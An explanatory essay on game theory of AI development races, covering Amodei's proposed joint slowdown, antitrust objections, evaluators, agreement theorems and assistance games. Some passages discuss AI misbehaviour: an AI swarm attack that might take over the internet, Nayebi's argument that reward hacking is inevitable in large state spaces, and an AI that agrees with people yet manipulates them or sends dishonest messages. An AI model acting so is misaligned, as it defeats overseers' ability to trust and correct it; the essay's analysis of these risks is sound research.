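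China's objection has some force. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. To Beijing, this looks like a request to slow down while China is behind. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay by a writer named Alberto. But Xi had warned in July about losing control of AI, as World Journal notes, so the Chinese government may object more to the terms than to the claim that AI is dangerous.

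A public refusal creates common knowledge just as a public pledge does. In September, anyone willing to pause only if everyone paused learned that two governments had refused, and that everyone else knew it too. A smaller group could still slow down together if its members, like A, B and C, needed only the others in the group to do the same.

### The charge that a joint slowdown would be a cartel

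David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of wanting to form a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to limit what they sell, usually to keep prices high. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." The Sherman Act, the antitrust law at issue, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight says in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could read a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

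Critics also argue that the rules would hurt smaller firms. Townhall points out that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of audits more easily than a startup can. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the evaluators as a way to raise rivals' costs, because Anthropic's restraint gives it an advantage only if governments impose the same restraint on its competitors.

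By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their evidence includes Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Public statements that assure a rival can therefore also help a plaintiff argue that there was an agreement. A conditional pledge seems especially risky because "we will if you will" sounds like an offer.

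The companies' financial interest in a joint slowdown doesn't settle whether it would harm the public. Customers of an ordinary cartel pay more and get less. Customers of AI companies that slowed down would also get less, but they would share in any reduction in the risk of disaster. The agreement will look like nothing more than a cartel to anyone who thinks that risk is negligible, but people who think the risk is large could support the agreement even if they doubt the companies' motives.

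Defenders of cooperation propose several legal routes. Lawfare suggests that regulators could promise to weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith safety research instead of treating cooperation on it as automatically illegal, and that Congress could protect some kinds of cooperation by statute. Companies currently have little guidance. The government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller firms have resisted Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

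He has also argued that regulation would work better than voluntary agreement, because it would cover companies that don't want to cooperate. This is a stronger reply to the cartel charge, since a law needs no agreement between competitors. Its penalties would also change the payoffs directly. But regulation doesn't answer Townhall's objection about startups unless the law exempts them or funds their audits.

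### Outside evaluators as a source of shared evidence

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for "verifiability" and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He suggests groups such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated practices, so rivals would not have to rely on the company's word alone.

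METR, OpenAI and Hugging Face each published an account of the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei's critics and supporters now argue from largely the same facts, but they still disagree about the danger. Amodei worries that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Il Foglio objects that he doesn't explain how he reached this forecast.

For an evaluator's findings to become common knowledge, they also have to be shared outside the company. According to Hot Air's summary of the principles that Amodei proposed in November, companies would disclose serious incidents publicly, while sensitive material might go only to evaluators or regulators. Rivals would then have to rely on the evaluators' judgement.

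That makes the evaluators' independence important. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A suspicious rival might trust an evaluator's reports less because of these ties, though neither shows that the evaluator would hide anything.

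Mowshowitz wrote in December that the companies were giving evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property. An evaluator with partial access may be able to confirm that one training run has stopped but unable to rule out that the company has started another.

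## The assumption that players are rational and know it of each other

An evaluator could tell one developer exactly what another has built, but not what the other will do next. To predict that, most models assume that players are rational and that each knows the others are. In game theory, a player is rational if it chooses what best serves its goals given its beliefs, even if those beliefs are false or those goals are terrible. A developer that races to get rich and wrongly thinks a disaster is impossible is rational in this sense.

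### What common knowledge of rationality rules out

In a prisoner's dilemma, rationality alone determines what players do, because defecting is best whatever a player believes. In other games, players must also know that their rivals are rational. In the earlier example, developer A races because it knows that its rival B is a sceptic about the risk, but A must also know that B is rational. If A thought there was a 20% chance that B would pause anyway, through confusion or indecision, A would do better to pause, because pausing is better for A whenever that chance is above 18%.

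We can repeat this kind of step. We first delete every strategy that isn't a best reply to any belief about the other players. We then delete every strategy that is a best reply only if someone might play a deleted one, and continue until no more can be deleted. The remaining strategies are called rationalizable, an idea the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced independently in 1984. If only the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge, players may choose any rationalizable strategy.

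In the assurance game, common knowledge of rationality rules out neither pausing nor racing. Player A can pause because it expects B to pause, or race because it expects B to race, and it can justify either expectation by what it thinks B expects of A. The players' expectations need not match, so A may pause while B races. All four outcomes are therefore possible, including the two in which only one player pauses, which aren't equilibria.

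Common knowledge of rationality doesn't prevent a crash in chicken either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both players get 3 if both swerve, a player who drives on alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 2, and both get 0 if they crash. Driving on is best for a player who thinks the probability that the other will swerve is above two thirds. Two players whose rationality is common knowledge will still crash if each puts that probability at 75%, because each is wrong about what the other expects.

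The assumption matters more when players take turns. In the encyclopedia's version of the centipede game, Alan and Fiona alternate for up to four moves, and each can end the game on their turn. If neither did, each would get 3. But Fiona would gain by ending it at the fourth move. Expecting this, Alan would end it at the third, and expecting that, Fiona would end it at the second. Alan therefore ends it immediately, and each gets 1. To reason this way, Alan must know that Fiona knows that he knows she is rational, and a longer game requires more levels of such knowledge. If two developers took turns cutting back in a slowdown, and each gained by quitting just before the other, the same reasoning would lead the first to quit immediately.

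This argument is puzzling, though, because if Alan lets the game continue, Fiona has to interpret a move that she was sure a rational Alan would never make. According to *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, theorists have reached apparently contradictory conclusions about such games. Some argue that common knowledge of rationality implies the backward argument, while others argue that the assumption itself is problematic or inconsistent in these games.

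### What it takes to reach an equilibrium

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) found that common knowledge matters less for reaching an equilibrium than economists had supposed.

If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each choice is best against the others' actual choices. Nobody has to know that anyone else is rational. In one of the paper's examples, Rowena and Colin get 2 each if they match on one option, 1 each if they match on the other, and nothing if they don't match. Each correctly expects the other to choose the worse option and chooses it too, although Rowena thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin is irrational.

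Players can usually only assign probabilities to what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger call these probabilities conjectures. In a game between two players, A and B, the conjectures form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures. Any action that B thinks A might choose must be a best reply to A's conjecture, because B knows A's payoffs and conjecture and knows that A is rational. The same is true with the roles reversed.

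Suppose that in an assurance game where a player needs to be 50% confident to pause, A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will pause, and B knows this. B can infer that A will race, so B will race too. But if A knows that B expects it to race, A can't still put the chance of B pausing at 40%. Only three pairs of conjectures are consistent with this mutual knowledge: both are certain that the other will pause, both are certain that the other will race, or both put the chance of the other pausing at exactly 50%. Knowing each other's expectations prevents mismatched beliefs, but it doesn't determine whether the developers pause or race.

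With three or more players, the conjectures have to be common knowledge, partly because two players may disagree about what a third will do. The players also need a common prior, which means their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Aumann and Brandenburger stress that these conditions are sufficient, not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident.

Rival developers would rarely meet even the two-player conditions. A company might learn a competitor's payoffs from years of public statements and still not know how likely the competitor thinks the company is to pause. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* finds attempts to justify Nash equilibrium in this way unsatisfactory, partly because of doubts about the common prior. A race model that predicts an equilibrium therefore assumes that the players' expectations are already consistent with each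 other, as well as that the players are rational.

### Thinking only a few steps ahead

In a well-known game, everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average can't be above 100, so it makes no sense to pick a number above 67. If everyone sees that, it makes no sense to go above 44. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit to 30, and after ten steps it is below 2. If the players' rationality is common knowledge, everyone picks 0.

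Real players stop reasoning much sooner. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the 1990s, many guesses fell near 33, which is right if the others average 50, or near 22, which is right if the others guess 33. Hardly anyone picked 0, and it would have lost, because to win a player has to think one step further than the others do.

So it matters how many steps of reasoning a result about AI races needs. The prisoner's dilemma needs one, the race against a sceptic needs two, and the global game described earlier needs many more. If two developers both receive signals of 0.4 for the value of a joint pause, with errors of up to 0.05, it takes fifteen steps to rule out pausing. Three steps rule it out only for signals up to about 0.16, so two developers who stopped after three could still both pause. But they might not, because each would have to guess how far ahead the other thinks,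 as the players did in the canteen experiment.

### Developers who copy what works

In evolutionary game theory, players copy others who are doing well instead of reasoning about what to do, so successful strategies spread through a population. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach to model an AI race.

In the basic model, pairs of developers drawn from a large population race to complete a fixed number of development steps. A safe developer advances at speed 1 and pays a cost at every step. An unsafe one avoids the cost and advances at a speed s greater than 1. The two share a small benefit at each step in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that is unsafe throughout has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. If others discover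 at any step that a developer is cutting corners, it earns nothing for that step.

Each developer is always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means that it starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. Now and then, one developer compares its average payoff with another's. It adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly payoffs guide imitation. Developers also switch strategy at random occasionally.

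When the final prize is much larger than everything earned along the way, two safe developers each get a payoff of ½ per step, in units of the prize divided by the number of steps. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and each get (1 − p)s/2. If only one is unsafe, it gets (1 − p)s and the safe one gets almost nothing. When p is above 1 − 1/s, developers are therefore better off both being safe than both being unsafe.

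Imitation favours the risk-dominant strategy, the one that earns more on average when half the population plays each. Safe play meets that test when ½ is more than (1 − p)(s + s/2), which means when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 50% faster, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78:

| Probability of a setback | What spreads | What would pay developers more |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe play | Unsafe play |
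| 0.33 to 0.78 | Unsafe play | Safe play |
| Above 0.78 | Safe and conditionally safe play | Safe play |

The middle row covers two games. Up to about 0.67, always safe and always unsafe form a prisoner's dilemma, and above that they form an assurance game in which unsafe play is risk-dominant. In global games, players reach the risk-dominant choice through a very long chain of reasoning, but here they reach it without reasoning, so the prediction doesn't depend on how well players reason.

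The top row is less reassuring than it looks, because "pays more" counts only the developers' earnings and the model gives people outside the race no payoff. Han and colleagues find that spreading the setback among the racers leaves these boundaries unchanged, but this version also omits any effect on outsiders. They also find that with more than two racers at a time, the middle region grows and the bottom one disappears, since a single unsafe developer is enough to win.

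Safe strategies do better in a very long race, where the earnings along the way matter most. If the risk is low enough, safe strategies spread even though developers would earn more by taking risks, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should then encourage risk-taking. A regulator would therefore have to know how long the race will last and how dangerous it is, both of which are disputed for AI.

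The results also depend on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same race on networks. Arranging developers in a regular grid changed little, but unsafe play became rarer under almost all conditions when a few developers had many connections and most had few. This suggests that regulators could concentrate on the best-connected companies.

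Players can learn by imitation only from races that have finished. This is realistic for ordinary AI products, where one company can watch another's launch succeed or fail, but much less so for a race to superintelligence, because a disaster might leave nobody to learn from it.

### People in a simulated race

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, discussed earlier, was a version of this race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, of whom 44% were from South Africa. Each participant played a company. A race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards, so its expected length was nine rounds. The winner got 100 units, worth £2, but lost everything if there was a setback. A single round paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units.

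As a benchmark, Fernández Domingos and Han worked out what players should do if they could only be safe throughout or unsafe throughout. These are one player's expected payoffs, with p as the maximum risk of a setback:

| | Opponent always safe | Opponent always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

Mutual safety is an equilibrium when 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), which requires p to be at least about 0.515. Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium when 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, which requires p to be at most about 0.921. Between these two values both are equilibria. Below that range only mutual unsafe play is, and above it only mutual safety is.

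Two of the three groups in the experiment, with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, were in that middle range. The payoffs imply that these two groups should have behaved very differently from each other. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player would need to be about 68% confident that the opponent would choose the safe move before choosing it too, while at 90%, 3% confidence would be enough. Yet participants chose the unsafe move about 56% of the time in both groups.

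They did so 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%. That group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect that was only just statistically significant. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that participants weren't behaving as the original model predicted.

The benchmark changes when players can respond to each other. Playing safe throughout is then never an equilibrium, because an opponent can make one unsafe move, then play safe and win by half a step at almost no risk. In a game with four strategies, equilibrium play is still unsafe at 60%. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the opponent. A player who does this against an unsafe opponent stays half a step behind and can't suffer a setback, because it doesn't win. This benchmark also predicts a change between 60% and 90% that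 participants didn't make.

An evolutionary model with the same four strategies fits the data better, but it fits best when imitation is weak. At the fitted value of β, a lead of 10 units raises the chance that one player copies another from 50% to only 52.5%, and a model with that much noise is hard to contradict.

The experiment has other limits as a test of AI companies. One person stood in for each company and played for a few pounds. Each choice also depended on everything that had happened before, so players' tendency to answer an unsafe move with another is a correlation and may not show the effect of a single unsafe move.

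### Language models as players

Some players in future conflicts may be AI systems. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios (2,009 in an earlier version), such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. An AI model wrote the scenarios from a list of known AI risks, fitting each scenario to a simple two-player game. Each language model played against a copy of itself, once and without communicating.

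Overall, the models chose the actions with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. The results varied greatly by game and by model:

| Game | Scenarios | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2–98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36–92% |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | 317 | 57% | 20–85% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50–92% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | 23–68% |
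| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 96–100% |

In the coordination game, the players only need to choose the same option, while in the battle of the sexes they also disagree about which option they would rather choose together.

A rational player who cares only about its own payoff would never cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but might well cooperate in an assurance game. Five of the 15 models cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the assurance game. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, cooperated in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas and 70% of assurance games. The stories also differed between games, so the payoffs may not explain the gap. But these models clearly weren't just maximising the payoffs in the table.

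The models' choices also depended on how the researchers described the game. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. Most earlier tests used abstract games, so they may have made language models look more selfish than they would be in a realistic setting. In the coordination game, changing the order of the options lowered the models' performance by 10.5 percentage points on average. Many had apparently been using "pick the first option" as a focal point, which works only if both players see the options in the same order.

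Adding a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player raised the share of beneficial choices by 31 percentage points. Messages and contracts also helped overall, but in the game of chicken they increased crashes from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. When told that the other side would swerve, models often drove on, as a rational player would if it believed the promise.

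The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so today's systems may behave differently. Coordinating with a copy is also easier than coordinating with a rival would be. When different models played each other, the share of beneficial outcomes was 6 percentage points lower on average.

### Treating a company or state as one player

Race models give each company or state a single ranking of outcomes, but a group may not have one. Suppose three factions of equal size run a company. The safety staff prefer pausing to slowing down, and slowing down to racing. The product staff prefer slowing down to racing, and racing to pausing. The strategists prefer racing to pausing, and pausing to slowing down, because they think slowing down gives up the lead without making anyone safe. A majority then prefers pausing to slowing down, a majority prefers slowing down to racing, and a majority prefers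 racing to pausing. Whatever the company does, a majority would prefer something else, so a rational company has no best choice.

A chief executive or president who can overrule everyone restores a single ranking, but that ranking is the leader's own. It may give weight to fame, re-election or a place in history, and it can change when the leader does. Rivals also have to work out whose view will prevail. When AI employees signed the July 2026 letter asking for ways to slow the race, a competitor learned what many of a company's staff wanted, but not what the company would do.

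One reply is that a model doesn't have to describe how anyone thinks as long as it predicts tendencies. Buyers and sellers don't work out an equilibrium, yet prices tend to rise when supply falls. Han and colleagues make a modest claim of this sort, saying that data on the AI race are hard to come by and that models can show which outcomes are possible under which conditions.

This is a fair defence of claims such as "more risk makes developers more careful", but they still have to match the evidence. People in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were somewhat more careful at a maximum risk of 60% than at 10%, but no more careful at 90%. Markets also have thousands of buyers and sellers, whose quirks mostly cancel out. AI development has a handful of companies and two leading states, so one leader's misjudgement could decide the result.

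## Shared prior beliefs and agreement between people and AI systems

Two leaders who reason perfectly and read the same reports may still disagree about how dangerous AI is, because they started from different beliefs. Many race models rule this out by assuming a common prior, so that players' beliefs differ only when their information does. Under this assumption, people cannot disagree once their beliefs are common knowledge. Computer scientists have used this result to study how much communication people and AI systems would need in order to agree about values.

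### Aumann's agreement theorem

Suppose Ana and Ben have a common prior, and each assigns a probability to some event. Aumann proved that if both probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. This is true even if they have very different evidence and neither knows the other's.

The proof uses Aumann's definition of common knowledge, in which we merge the overlapping groups of states that each person can't tell apart. Let P be the merged group that contains the true state, and let q be Ana's probability for the event. Because q is common knowledge, she would assign the event probability q in each of her groups inside P. Those groups make up P, so the event's probability across P is an average of these equal values, which is q. Ben's groups also make up P, so by the same reasoning his probability equals the event's probability across P. With a common prior, the probability across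 P is the same for both, so Ana and Ben must agree.

Two people can know each other's probability for an event and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, like the faces of a four-sided die. Suppose the die has landed on 1, but neither Ana nor Ben can see it. Ana learns only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is a 4. Both know what kind of information the other gets. Each then judges how likely it is that the number is 1 or 4.

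Ana knows the number is low, so her answer is 1/2. Ben knows it isn't 4, so his is 1/3. Ana can also rule out 4, so she knows Ben's answer. Ben knows Ana's answer because it would be 1/2 whether the number was low or high. But Ben can't rule out 3. If the number were 3, Ana couldn't rule out 4 and wouldn't know whether his answer was 1/3 or 1. The answers are therefore not common knowledge, and the two can disagree.

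Now they announce their answers in turn. Ben says "one third", which makes it public that the number isn't 4. If Ana had a high number, she would now know that it was 3, and her answer would drop to 0. Instead she says "one half", so Ben can rule out 3. That leaves 1 and 2, so his answer also becomes one half.

Agreement is harder to reach in real conversations because people don't know how much evidence an opinion is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start out believing that every bias of a coin is equally likely, and each tosses it in private. One then thinks the next toss has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, and the other thinks 1/3. If they know that each tossed once, they can infer that one saw heads and the other tails, and both move to 1/2. But 2/3 could also come from three heads in four tosses. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, they may have to announce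 several revised figures before they agree.

The theorem also holds approximately when common knowledge is only approximate. Monderer and Samet showed that if two people's probabilities are common p-belief, they can differ by at most 2(1 − p), which is two percentage points when p is 99%. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proves related bounds that also cover people who communicate over a noisy channel.

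### How long agreement takes

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that people with a common prior can reach approximate agreement in a fairly short conversation. He had expected to find that the conversation would take too long, which could have explained why people who would always agree eventually still disagree in practice. If two people take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, they will agree within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after 1/(δε²) messages, up to a constant factor. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the formula gives 1,000. Halving ε quadruples the number, but it doesn't depend on how much the two people know.

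Bayesians, who update their probabilities correctly on evidence, respond to each other's opinions much more than people usually do. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050. Alice hears this and still thinks 90%. Her 90% already takes his opinion into account, so she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average.

Each new estimate therefore equals the last one plus a change that averages zero, so each message raises the average square of the estimates by the average square of the change. If the two still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the rise is at least δε². The average square of estimates between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rises.

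Aaronson also showed that messages of two bits each are enough, and extended the result to larger groups. Imitating ideal Bayesians with limited computing power is much harder, because his method takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). He concluded that the length of the conversation doesn't explain most disagreement, which leaves differing priors as the most likely explanation.

### Agreement as a model of alignment

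*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as agreement between people and AI systems, using a framework first circulated in 2025. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents exchange ratings until, for every objective, the expected scores of any two agents differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. If ε is 0.05 and two people and an AI system expect honesty scores of 0.80, 0.83 and 0.84, they agree on honesty. If the AI system instead expects 0.87, they do not agree, because its score differs from the first person's by 0.07.

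Nayebi allows agents to have different priors and measures how far apart two priors are by their prior distance, ν. For two people with one prior each, ν is the sum of the differences between the probabilities they give each state. If one gives an event a 10% chance and the other 45%, they differ by 35 points on the event and 35 on its not happening, so ν is 0.7. The agents first exchange messages until their beliefs are consistent with a common prior. They then adopt such a prior and continue with Aaronson's procedure.

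In the first stage, a surprising message splits one of an agent's information groups. If there are D possible states, each of the N agents can go through at most D − 1 splits. Nayebi argues that while agents disagree, at least one split happens every O(N) messages. The first stage therefore takes at most about N²D messages for each objective.

This argument seems to assume more than that agents are rational. Two people with no private information might start with probabilities of 10% and 45% for the same event. Neither learns anything about the event from hearing the other's figure, so no group splits, and they can reach a common prior only if at least one of them changes their mind without new evidence. The procedure looks more convincing when agents have a lot of private information, because sharing it can make their starting points irrelevant.

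Nayebi's main results for agents with unlimited computing power are these, up to constant factors:

| Bound | Cost | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| General lower bound | MN² log(1/ε) bits | Any procedure, in the worst case |
| Stronger lower bound | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits | Worst case for two-stage procedures in which no single bit changes beliefs much, given certain information structures |
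| Upper bound | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages | Nayebi's own procedure |

In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi summarised the first result by saying that aligning AI to "all human values" is not tractable. The formula supports this only if the number of values is enormous. The lower bound doubles when the number of objectives, M, doubles, so a thousand objectives need about a thousand times as many bits as one, which might be feasible. The number of bits becomes impractically large if M is as large as the number of states, as it would be if people needed a separate objective for every situation. The theorem doesn't establish whether human values are like that, since this depends on facts about people. If many values follow from a few, learning about one also gives information about others, and the worst case may never arise.

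Large state spaces are a more serious problem. Thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion states, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. Under the stronger lower bound, the amount of communication the agents need grows at least in proportion to the number of states, unless their priors are very close.

Limited computing power makes rare dangers especially hard to agree on. If agents learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling, and their priors differ only about something that happens once in a million cases, they need on the order of a million samples to find the difference. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, is inevitable in large state spaces. His proof shows only that sampling will miss rare cases. A system that searches hard for high scores may well exploit those cases, but the proof doesn't show that it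 will. He advises agreeing on a small set of values and concentrating testing on the situations where mistakes would do the most harm, which is sensible whether or not reward hacking is inevitable.

### Whether agreement is enough

An AI system could meet Nayebi's standard without being aligned in the ordinary sense. Agents can agree without being accurate, as Aaronson points out, and even without sharing what they know. Suppose a person and an AI system each see a different one of two tossed coins and estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 50%, and they will keep saying 50% however many times they exchange estimates, although together they have enough information to know the answer.

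An AI system can also agree with people about what is good without doing it. It might predict a person's ratings perfectly and use that knowledge to manipulate her. Nayebi notes that agents can agree on the best action instead of on scores, by assigning that action a 1 and every other action a 0. But the system still has to take the action and send honest messages. The tolerance δ can also allow serious failures. If δ is 0.01, a system that makes a million decisions a day could disagree completely with its users in 10,000 of them, which might be the dangerous ones.

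Nayebi defends his model as a best case. If agreement is too hard for honest agents with unlimited computing power, he argues, it will be at least as hard for real ones. This is a good reply to the complaint that his agents are unrealistic, but it assumes that alignment requires agreement. In an assistance game, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing at first what they are. Such a machine could ask before taking a risky step and serve her well while remaining unsure about most of her values. The lower bounds apply to getting everyone to agree on every objective, a more demanding goal than building a useful and safe assistant.

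### Do rational people have to share a prior?

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1960s that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities. He didn't think the evidence was conclusive, since such people may suspect each other of systematic biases.

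Aaronson describes an argument for Harsanyi's point. If two people's priors differ, something must have caused the difference, such as their teachers or friends. They had the same prior before that influence, so their seemingly different priors are really the results of different experiences. If we trace the causes back far enough, only genes are left, and it seems odd to trust an opinion that you would have rejected if you had been born with different genes.

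In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), the economist Stephen Morris disputed the assumption. Rationality requires a person's probabilities to be consistent and to change correctly with new evidence, but it doesn't determine which probabilities she starts with, any more than it determines her tastes. Shared experience may bring people's probabilities closer together, but only on questions where there is plenty of it. Morris's objection seems especially strong for AI disasters, because nobody has a record of past cases that would show how often they happen.

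Faruk Gul raised a different problem in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998). Economists often describe a common prior as what players believed before they received any private information. In many models, players always had private information, so this description can't justify an assumption about what people believe now.

Aumann replied in the same year that the assumption can be understood as restricting people's present beliefs. For example, suppose a ticket pays £100 if some event happens, and Ana puts the chance at 10% while Ben puts it at 45%. If Ana sells Ben the ticket for £30, she expects to gain £20 and he expects to gain £15. If it is common knowledge that both expect to gain, they can't have a common prior, because one person's gain is the other's loss.

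This answers Gul's complaint that the assumption has no clear meaning, but not Morris's doubt that it is true. The test is also hard to apply to the worst AI risks because nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on them.

### Disagreement about disaster

People who follow AI closely disagree by far more than Ana and Ben do. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 AI experts and experienced forecasters to examine why they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't.

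Private information is unlikely to explain much of a disagreement that survives weeks of discussion. The participants probably had different priors or doubted each other's judgement. Either would be a problem for race models in which every player has the same estimate of the risk.

Different estimates of risk can block a pause even when both developers are worried. Suppose that developers A and B can each race in two ways, by training more powerful systems or by releasing them sooner. Each activity has the same payoffs as the earlier example, 3 for a joint pause and 5(1 − p) for racing alone, where p is the risk per racer. A developer will therefore join a pause only if it estimates p at 40% or more.

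| Activity | A's estimate of p | B's estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 45% | 5% |
| Early release | 5% | 45% |

If B shared A's estimates, both could pause training, because each would expect only 2.75 from racing alone. If A shared B's estimates, both could pause releases for the same reason. But with the estimates in the table, neither pause is an equilibrium. B would break a training pause because it expects 4.75 from racing alone, and A would break a release pause.

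Talking may solve this if the estimates come from private information, for example if A has seen a training run go wrong. If the developers have different priors, they need new evidence, perhaps a lot of it. Suppose a minor accident happens in training, and such an accident is four times as likely if training will lead to disaster as if it won't. A's estimate for training rises from 45% to 77%, and B's rises from 5% to 17%. Both have updated correctly on the same public fact, but they are now further apart in percentage points, and B still won't pause. A second accident of the same kind would raise B's estimate to 46%, which is enough for B to pause.

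The developers could also make a deal without agreeing on which activity is dangerous. By its own estimates, each expects a total of about 2.4 if they race at both activities and 6 if they pause both. Each would gain only 1.75 by breaking the half of the deal that it considers unnecessary, so a reliable penalty larger than that would keep both to the deal.

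## Alignment modelled as a cooperative game between a person and a machine

Rival developers may differ in both their goals and their beliefs. The best-known game-theoretic model of alignment removes the conflict over goals by giving a person and a machine the same payoff. They can still fail because the machine doesn't know at first what that payoff depends on.

### The assistance game

In inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, a machine watches a person and infers which goals would make her behaviour optimal. But someone making coffee efficiently isn't trying to show anyone how to make it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) therefore models learning as a two-player game, now called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world, see each other's actions and get the same payoff at every step. This payoff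 depends on a parameter θ that represents the person's preferences. Only she knows θ, but both players know the prior over its possible values, and the structure of the game is common knowledge.

In one example, a person and a machine make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The person first makes two items while the machine watches. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

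Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 to her. A machine that assumes people make whatever they like best infers only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but the machine infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own output and gains 4.1 from the machine's. In the best equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. She teaches the machine without being told to, because its output is part of her payoff.

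This works only if both use the same code. The code above is "I make what I like", but "I make what I don't like" would also be an equilibrium if the machine read her example that way. These are the payoffs when θ is 1, so that only paperclips have any value:

| | Machine assumes she makes what she likes | Machine assumes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **She makes what she likes** | 92 | 2 |
| **She makes what she doesn't like** | 0 | 90 |

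With paperclips, the first code is an obvious focal point. Other signals are less clear. For example, if a machine proposes a plan and the person doesn't answer, they may approve of the plan or may not have read it.

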